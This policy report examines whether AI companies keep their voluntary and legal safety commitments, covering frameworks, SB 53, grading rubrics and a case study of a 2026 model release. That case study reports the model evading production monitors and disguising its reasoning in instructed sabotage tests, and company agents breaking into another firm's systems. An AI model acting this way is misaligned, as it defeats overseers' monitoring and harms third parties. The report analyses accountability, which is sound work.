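# Judging whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, and what inconsistent safety decisions show

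## What AI companies have promised about safety

A safety commitment is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something to limit harm from its AI systems. Since 2023 the leading AI developers have made many of them. They have said they will test new models for dangerous abilities, protect those models from theft, publish the test results and, in some cases, hold a model back until it is safe enough to release. The companies discussed most often are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. Nearly all of the commitments were voluntary at first, and each company still mostly decides for itself whether it has kept them.

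AI companies made eight safety promises to the White House in 2023 and another pledge at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Over the same period, they wrote their own detailed rules, known as safety frameworks, for testing their most capable models for severe risks and responding to what they find. Since January 2026, a California law has made part of what these frameworks cover a legal duty.

### Promises to governments

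Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the commitments. The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release to find failures ("red-teaming"), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model) and to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments concerned public trust: marking AI-generated content, reporting what models can and cannot do, researching risks to society,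 and using AI to address large problems such as climate change.

The scope was narrower than the list suggests. The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose new model only caught up with GPT-4 had no obligations for that model. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best. As Wang and colleagues complain, the text is often too vague to settle what would count as keeping it. For example, it is unclear what a company has to do to "empower" its trust and safety team. The White House also created no way to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. The commitments were meant to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and they outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

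In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to write and follow rules for severe risks, with specific protections triggered at each level of risk. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such rules, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Some companies published late. xAI released a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and released a fuller version only in August, six months past its own deadline. Gallagher describes the delay in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, a group that tracks such promises.

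### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Most of the frameworks include a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection), a test of whether a model has reached it, a safeguard the company must then have in place, and someone responsible for making decisions.

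OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats at the point where a model can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough to let that person create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what the same person could have got from the tools available in 2021.

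OpenAI then has to find out whether a new model has reached the threshold. Nobody can test this directly by giving a novice the model and seeing whether they make a weapon, so the company runs evaluations that are supposed to indicate when a model may have reached it. It runs them during development and again before release. It prioritizes the biological tests and treats them as indicators for chemical weapons too.

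If the model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have security controls that meet its High standard, to prevent theft of the weights. Before releasing the model to outsiders, it must also have safeguards against misuse that meet a High standard. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A higher threshold, "Critical", applies to models that could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards for that level, and until it does, the rule is to halt further development.

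Other companies use the same parts but combine them differently, which affects what outsiders can hold them to. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an alert threshold below each "critical capability level", and the company looks more closely at any model that reaches it. The company may respond with new safeguards, or with a new alert threshold if staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable. In deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, the company may consider what rival models already offer, because another model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already publicly available with few protections.

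Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) needs the most careful reading because, for each threshold, it lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. For biological and chemical weapons, the first column says that Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as the present ones, including classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers). The standard in the second column is a "strong argument" from developers that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but makes no guarantee, and it expressly declines to commit to the whole second column unilaterally. An assessor who quotes the second column as a commitment will accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise it never made. The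 chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors pose anyway.

The wording of commitments varies widely, as Meta's and xAI's frameworks show. In the versions that METR compared in December 2025, Meta said it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. xAI said only that it "may utilize" the thresholds and procedures in its framework, which commits it to very little. Yet xAI also set one of the most checkable rules in the field: by Gallagher's account, it would not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. METR found that all twelve frameworks had rules about safeguards on release, but only eight set conditions for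 halting development, and only seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. xAI's framework lacked both the halting conditions and the stated intention. Testing that does not try to draw out a model's full abilities can make a dangerous model look safe.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes this arrangement a legal duty. Its main requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework.

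The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be, so a company may choose undemanding rules. But it breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. It may change the framework, provided that it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

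With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement. It can do this in the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that companies publish with a model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

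These duties have been in force since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California's yearly summaries of incidents and staff reports do not begin until January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, but California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

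New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish, implement and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Registration opened in November 2026. Illinois's law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws, so the New York, California and Illinois laws could all be short-lived.

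The EU's AI Act places duties on makers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to show that they meet those duties. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act as adopted gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Code has stricter requirements for thresholds than SB 53. In the passage that METR quotes, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one that the current model has not reached. This prevents a company from keeping a framework in which its model has already passed every threshold.

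It is unclear which of a company's safety documents the law makes binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls that document significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to concentrate on the most important measures and will handle statutory definitions elsewhere. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law.

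SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One text would not easily serve both purposes, so the companies have some reason to have separate documents. But a company could then break the more detailed promise without breaking the one the law enforces. It might still violate the ban on misleading statements if it misdescribed what it had done.

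### Kept, good enough, and believable

People who ask whether a company is serious about its safety promises are often asking about three things at once: compliance, adequacy and credibility. Compliance is whether the company did what it committed to do. In the biology example, this means whether OpenAI ran its tests before release and had High-standard safeguards ready once the model crossed the threshold. Adequacy is whether the commitment would reduce the risk enough if the company kept it. OpenAI could follow every step and still release a model that helps a novice build a weapon, because the High standard was too low. Credibility is how strong a reason the commitment gives outsiders to expect that the company will keep it when doing so is against its commercial interests, such as when a rival is about to launch and the company's best model has just failed a test.

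The same company can score very differently on compliance and adequacy. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows its Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. If so, Anthropic would score well on compliance and badly on adequacy.

A demanding promise may instead push a company to understate what its systems can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. In February 2026 the company dropped its core promise to pause. The research group GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judged that on balance it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints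 than to make commitments it will not follow in practice. Gallagher thinks the old requirements were sound but failed because they applied only to Anthropic.

Critics also confuse these questions. Gallagher writes that the companies "aren't following their own rules", citing both Anthropic's rewriting of its policy and cases in which xAI allegedly ignored a rule that was still in force. These are different faults. A company that changes a rule through its own amendment procedure has not broken that rule, though the change gives people a reason to trust its next rule less.

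### Why outsiders see so little

Compliance should be the easiest of the three to settle because it takes only the text, which is usually public, and the facts, but the company holds most of the facts. In the biology example, OpenAI decides what "meaningful" assistance is, chooses and runs the tests, judges whether the results cross the threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, and then writes the system card. Outsiders come in only at that last step. Even full access would not remove the need for judgment. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

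Companies have good reasons for some of the secrecy. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, and a company may not be allowed to release information it has shared with a government. Wang and colleagues accept both points. They also note that only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. This makes a company's silence hard to interpret. When they scored 16 companies on public evidence through the end of 2024, 11 got zero for the security of their weights. Those 11 may have had poor security, or adequate security that they had not described.

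SB 53 improves access to safety information, though more for the state than for the public. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Companies send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

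The companies' provisions for outside review are also limited. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic must also arrange an external review of its regular risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though that review may be private and may cover only parts of the report. Without such a request, the policy requires an external review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report has significant redactions. Anthropic determines whether a model has crossed that threshold, and its executives, board or trust judge whether the redactions are significant.

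## Turning a promise into something that can be checked

The companies hold most of the facts, but the wording of a promise is public, so anyone can check whether it is precise enough to tell if the company has broken it. A reader can, for example, split the promise into seven parts: what triggers it, how the company measures the trigger, which models and uses the promise covers, what the company must then do, by when, who decides, and what exceptions apply.

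If a commitment is missing a part, the company can answer almost any accusation of breaking it. It can say that a report is still coming if the commitment set no deadline, or that a model wasn't covered if the commitment didn't define which models were. Critics may still show that the company behaved badly, but they can rarely show that it broke the commitment.

OpenAI's rule on biological threats has a trigger, an action, a deadline (before release) and a decision-maker. But it depends on whether the model gives a novice "meaningful" help, and the threshold includes no score for deciding that. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, xAI's framework set numerical thresholds but did not specify how crossing one would lead to safeguards. An outsider could therefore prove that a model had crossed a threshold without being able to identify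 anything xAI had failed to do.

### The White House promise to publish reports

The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is good to practise on because it is short and critics have accused companies of breaking it. The companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The White House's September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same sentence with a different scope.

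| Part | What the text provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The public release of a new, significant model | Which models are significant, and whether a preview is a public release |
| Measurement | Nothing | How to tell that one model is "overall more powerful" than another |
| Coverage | In July, models beyond the industry frontier; in September, models beyond the company's own best | Whether the September wording binds the July signatories |
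| Action | A report on safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and the results of adversarial testing | How much detail is enough |
| Deadline | Nothing | Whether a report that comes weeks later counts |
| Decision-maker | Nothing | Who judges whether a model is in scope |
| Exceptions | Dangerous-capability results that it would be irresponsible to publish | Who judges what is irresponsible |

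Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. It had advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the model was behind the frontier. Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the promise almost certainly applied. Google published a six-page model card on April 16. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google called any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

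Google's best defence is that it called the model first "experimental" and then a "preview". It publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025). But people outside the company could already use the preview through two Google products, and Google was offering the model widely to American college students. A model can also stay experimental permanently. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

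Google could also concede that March was a public release and still deny the breach, because the promise has no deadline. OpenAI could make the same defence for its Deep Research model, whose system card it published weeks after launch. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of failing to honour the similar pledge it had made in Seoul. They also asked it to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible, and to commit to a timetable for its reports (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. In its *Open Letter Background Information*, PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, alleges only that Google violated the "spirit" of the pledge.

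The content of the report is a stronger basis for a complaint. The promised reports include the results of adversarial testing, and the exception for information that would be irresponsible to disclose covers only dangerous capabilities. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, complained that Google's card lacked such results.

People also disagreed about what "significant" means. In April 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model." The company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks, and the White House scope gives OpenAI's position some support. But OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risk, though not enough to block its release. Anyone who takes "significant" to mean "possibly more dangerous than models already released" would have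 wanted a report.

Wang and colleagues tried to make the White House text checkable after the fact. They split the reporting promise into seven yes-or-no questions, each based on a verbatim excerpt, and wrote criteria for a yes. Amazon, for example, got no point for adversarial testing because it had described its methods without giving the results. Across all eight commitments, two scorers working separately agreed on 363 of 480 verdicts (75.6%) before discussing the rest. The researchers name ambiguous wording as a main source of the disagreement. Because the questions come from the text, which sets no deadline, none of the seven concerns timing.

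A version that two readers would apply in the same way could run like this:

> We will publish a report on each new model no later than the day when anyone other than our staff and contracted testers can first use it. This applies whatever we call the release, including "experimental" or "preview". A model is new if it has a new name or version number, or if we have retrained it since our last report. The report will give the result of every safety test run before release, the number of adversarial attempts and how many succeeded, and the names of all outside testers. If the model scores no higher than a model we have already reported on in every dangerous-capability test listed in the appendix, we may publish those scores instead. Our head of safety may withhold a result that would help someone cause serious harm. The report will then name the test, and we will send the result to the government's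 AI testing body the same day.

Under this wording, Google would have been about three weeks late with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI would have had to publish either a report on GPT-4.1 or a page of scores. The listed tests replace the word "significant". A cut-off in computing operations, which California uses, would be simpler to apply but would miss a small model with dangerous abilities. Companies would still use some judgment about what to withhold, but outsiders would know that they had withheld something. The new wording also does not ensure that the tests are adequate, so a company could run poor tests and report them on time. A company could fairly object that it would have to publish far more reports, some on trivial updates.

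### Grading the written frameworks

The safety frameworks are longer and more technical than the White House text, and several groups have graded them. The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

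Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%. A framework that never mentions the criterion gets 0%, and one that only acknowledges it gets 10%. Partial treatment with sparse detail gets 25%, a structured approach with important gaps 50%, and substantial detail with minor gaps 75%. Excellent treatment gets 90% and exemplary treatment 100%. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be, then grouped them into four dimensions that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance.

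| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
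| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These marks are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational. A fairer comparison may be with an imaginary company that matched the best existing company on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

In the detailed scores, the companies' promises are weakest on measurement. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and none scored more than 10% for numerical standards that their safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum share of attempts to get round them that may succeed. Seven companies also scored 10% or less on how often they will test, though Naver promises to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. The companies do better on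 decision-making, with ten scoring at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often weaken their commitment to act, especially when the action is a pause.

Some exceptions depend on other companies. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so Meta's obligations shrink as its rivals' models improve.

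Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, assess whether its planned response is adequate, or determine whether it kept its commitments. They think the frameworks currently work better for helping a company learn than for holding it to account. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that updated frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority, although the index uses SaferAI's indicators and so is not entirely separate evidence.

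There are three reasons to treat the scores with some caution. The researchers revised their text in 2026 but still graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so the 34% does not describe the policy now in force. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework. And the line between "partial" and "moderate" is a matter of opinion, so they published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

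Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a simpler rubric in 2024, with seven broad criteria that a grader marks from A to F. They did not apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues point out that a criterion such as "robustness" describes a desirable property but does not specify which practices would satisfy it, so two graders could reasonably give the same framework different letters. A company can use the 65 criteria to see what to add to its framework, but they measure only whether the framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. A grader assessing robustness broadly would at least have reason to notice that problem.

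### When vagueness is reasonable

Companies have serious arguments against exact wording. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft says its qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of frontier risk is "nascent and evolving". A numerical threshold that a company sets too early can be worse than none. Staff may work to pass the test instead of reducing the danger, and xAI's numerical limit on lying, for instance, is only as good as the one test used to measure it. An exact rule can also distort judgment, as Karnofsky said of Anthropic's original policy.

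This defence works for only some parts of a promise. Nobody yet knows which test score means that a novice could build a weapon, or how to prove that a safeguard will hold against a model far stronger than today's, so a company can honestly be vague about both. But it needs no new science to say who signs off on a release, when it will publish a report, whether a preview counts, or whether it "will" do something or merely "may".

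The SaferAI scores fit this division. In risk analysis, a hypothetical company that matched the best score on every item would still get only 39%, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet. In governance, it would get 75%, while the median company gets 20%. Most companies could therefore write much firmer governance rules today by copying their competitors.

Scientific uncertainty is also a poor reason for leaving a risk out altogether. Cohere excludes the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves because it says research on that risk lacks mature methods. It could instead have promised to reconsider the exclusion on a fixed date.

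A company that doesn't know the right number can still commit to a procedure. For models under its stricter deployment standard, Anthropic's May 2025 policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was within the accepted range. A company that does this can set the number late, as long as it does so before it sees the results.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has offered another defence, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. That may justify an exception, but the company can specify what a rival must have done, what evidence is enough, and when the public will hear that the exception has been used. Otherwise each company can use the others to justify weaker safeguards, and the standard falls for everyone.

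Legal risk may also explain some of the vagueness, because under California's law a company could commit a violation by breaking any precise commitment in its framework. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, but argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. An outsider cannot tell from the text alone whether vague wording reflects scientific or legal caution.

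### Why a high mark says nothing about conduct

SaferAI graded the frameworks as written, so a company that works carefully but writes little will score worse than one that writes well and ignores its own document. xAI got credit for promising to share evaluation results, although it had released Grok 4 without a model card. Companies outside the five leading developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Those companies may have found better practices, or they may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

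The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's text was more explicit. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts things such as safety research and model cards, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta scored 5%.

Precise promises also make breaches easier to find. If one company promises a report on the day of release and another promises one "as appropriate", only the first has a deadline it can miss. An assessor who only counts broken promises will therefore penalize companies for making precise ones.

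## Checking one model release against the company's own rules

A new model triggers many of a company's promises at once, and the company usually publishes a system card at about the same time. A release is therefore the best moment to check whether the company is keeping its word. The check has five steps:

1. Save the safety framework as it stands on the day of release, together with the system card.
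2. List every duty that the model triggers, in the framework's exact words.
3. Look for evidence on each duty in the system card.
4. Ask the company about every duty on which the card has too little evidence.
5. Give each duty a verdict of met, not met, disputed or unknowable.

Saved copies matter because companies edit these documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has change-log entries for three days in the month after publication. On September 9, OpenAI revised a section on how the model reasons about being graded and removed a comparison chart. On September 22, it corrected some medical test scores. OpenAI logged the edits openly, but the current card differs from the one released with the model.

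An assessor listing a company's duties should note which action each one covers. Running a test, acting on the result and publishing the result are separate duties, so a company that tests a model but doesn't publish the results has still kept a promise to test. The assessor should also check the verbs, because "we require" creates a duty and "we expect" may not.

Both "met" and "not met" need evidence. A rule is "disputed" when the main facts are clear but the company and its critics read the rule differently, and "unknowable" when only the company has the deciding facts. A single release will usually get a mix of all four ratings.

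### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the first model the company had rated "Critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

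On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Further tests had confirmed the rating by September 1, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI released Astra two days later with new safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

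The April 2025 rules are the ones to compare this with, because they were apparently still in force. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that a new version was on the way, but the definitions in Astra's system card match the April 2025 text almost word for word.

| What the Preparedness Framework provides | What OpenAI reports | Verdict |
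|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | It announced stricter controls the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical | Met |
| Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | It paused work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest | Unknowable |
| Have safeguards during development that sufficiently minimize the risk | It encrypted the model, isolated its test environments and monitored its actions | Measures reported; sufficiency unknowable |
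| The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides | Both happened, based on an internal safeguards report | Met |
| Publish the scope of testing, the results in each risk category, the reasons for release and the safeguards | It published a detailed system card on release day | Met |
| Make the case for the safeguards robust to the model's ability to undermine them | It found that Astra can evade some monitors when told to | Unknowable |
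| "Expect" to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August | Did not happen, but not a firm promise |

The framework allows the release of a Critical model, but requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI decides whether those safeguards are enough. Critics who assume that "Critical" means "never release" are judging the company by a rule that is not in its framework.

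OpenAI seems to have applied the threshold itself honestly. Its experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser without suggesting how. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that worked on a build without some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI could have used that finding to justify a lower rating but didn't.

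The duty to halt development is the hardest to judge. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and it presented its August measures as a way to continue development safely. It could argue that the new controls were the Critical standard, so only work that didn't meet them had to stop. It could also argue that the duty began when it confirmed the rating, because the framework calls for a halt only when a model has reached Critical, and for additional safeguards when a model may be about to reach it. OpenAI had most of the safeguards in place by the time it announced the confirmation.

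Neither argument can be checked from outside. The framework lists the practices that make up its High standard for security, from access controls to independent audits. In the card, OpenAI describes what it did for Astra but names no Critical standard that Astra had to meet. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI set a standard and met it, or did what it could and then judged the result sufficient. The rule requires OpenAI to specify the standard but does not explicitly require the company to publish it, so an assessor should ask OpenAI when it specified the standard and what the standard contains.

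The pauses in training don't prove that the halt rule worked. OpenAI stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. In a longer pause, which fits the rule better, OpenAI held back certain large training runs for future versions of Astra while it set higher safety and security requirements. It restarted the main run on August 28, after those requirements were in place.

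Outsiders also cannot tell whether the safeguards were good enough. Under the framework, OpenAI sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. OpenAI reports that Astra, without its usual monitors, resisted 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. Four outside companies also found no bypass severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But the card does not give the threshold for the 91.5% result, so OpenAI may have required 90% or 70%. OpenAI did not promise to publish its thresholds, so leaving them out is not a breach.

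The framework sets out another duty in a separate table, where it is easy to miss. If a model is High or Critical in any main risk category and can also undermine its safeguards, the framework calls for a safeguards case that is "robust to the discovered capability and/or propensity". The column heading, "Potential response", gives OpenAI some discretion, although the text above it says the company "will take the following steps".

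This duty matters for Astra because of its results in a sabotage test. OpenAI told it to carry out hidden sabotage, such as disabling monitoring, while doing ordinary coding work in a replica of the company's systems. A specialized monitor that could see all of Astra's reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's production monitoring did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided the priority level that alerts the security team. OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. This is a reasonable argument about Astra's tendencies, but the rule also covers its capabilities, which the argument doesn't fully address. The internal safeguards report may address them, but only a summary is public.

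An assessor can save time by first checking whether a different rating would have changed what the company had to do. For example, OpenAI judged that Astra fell below the High threshold for speeding up AI research. Even if this was wrong, a High rating would have required only security controls at the High standard, which Astra already needed because of its biological and cyber abilities.

At the end of September, OpenAI held back a later Astra model, saying that it did not quite meet the company's bar for "staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the company complied with its Preparedness Framework, which has no published pass mark for staying within scope and authorization.

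### The missing risk tiers

Eleven days after Astra's release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a different set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It defines tiers from 1 to 3 for three of these risks. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI promised to assign every new model a tier for each risk, but didn't do so for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. If so, OpenAI would have broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53.

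Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance. OpenAI also repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, but neither statement shows whether it assigned the tiers.

The text requires less than the charge suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also wrote that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, which is not quite a promise to publish the tier. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI can't have left one out for that risk.

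A reader can work out Astra's tier for two of the other risks. The tier 3 definition for cyberattacks is nearly identical to the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, so Astra belongs in tier 3. The tier 2 definition for weapons matches the High threshold for biological and chemical threats, so Astra belongs in tier 2 for that risk. Astra's system card covers both biological and cyber abilities at length, so Forlini's claim that the system cards have no section corresponding to any of the four risks is too strong. OpenAI could have prevented this part of the dispute by adding one line to the card.

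A more serious gap is that OpenAI never concludes which loss-of-control tier Astra is in. In tier 2, a model performs broadly like a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra's system card has a great deal of evidence on this. For example, in reasoning traces of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed instructions to disguise or reshape its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's framework calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", which may explain the omission. But OpenAI also says in the framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe loss-of-control harms are, so some assessment should exist.

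The verdict is disputed. The Midas Project would have a stronger case if it stopped demanding a number in every category and instead asked where OpenAI had published the loss-of-control assessment summary that SB 53 requires. OpenAI could point to the card's long sections on alignment and monitoring, but it is up to the state of California to decide whether they count as a summary.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

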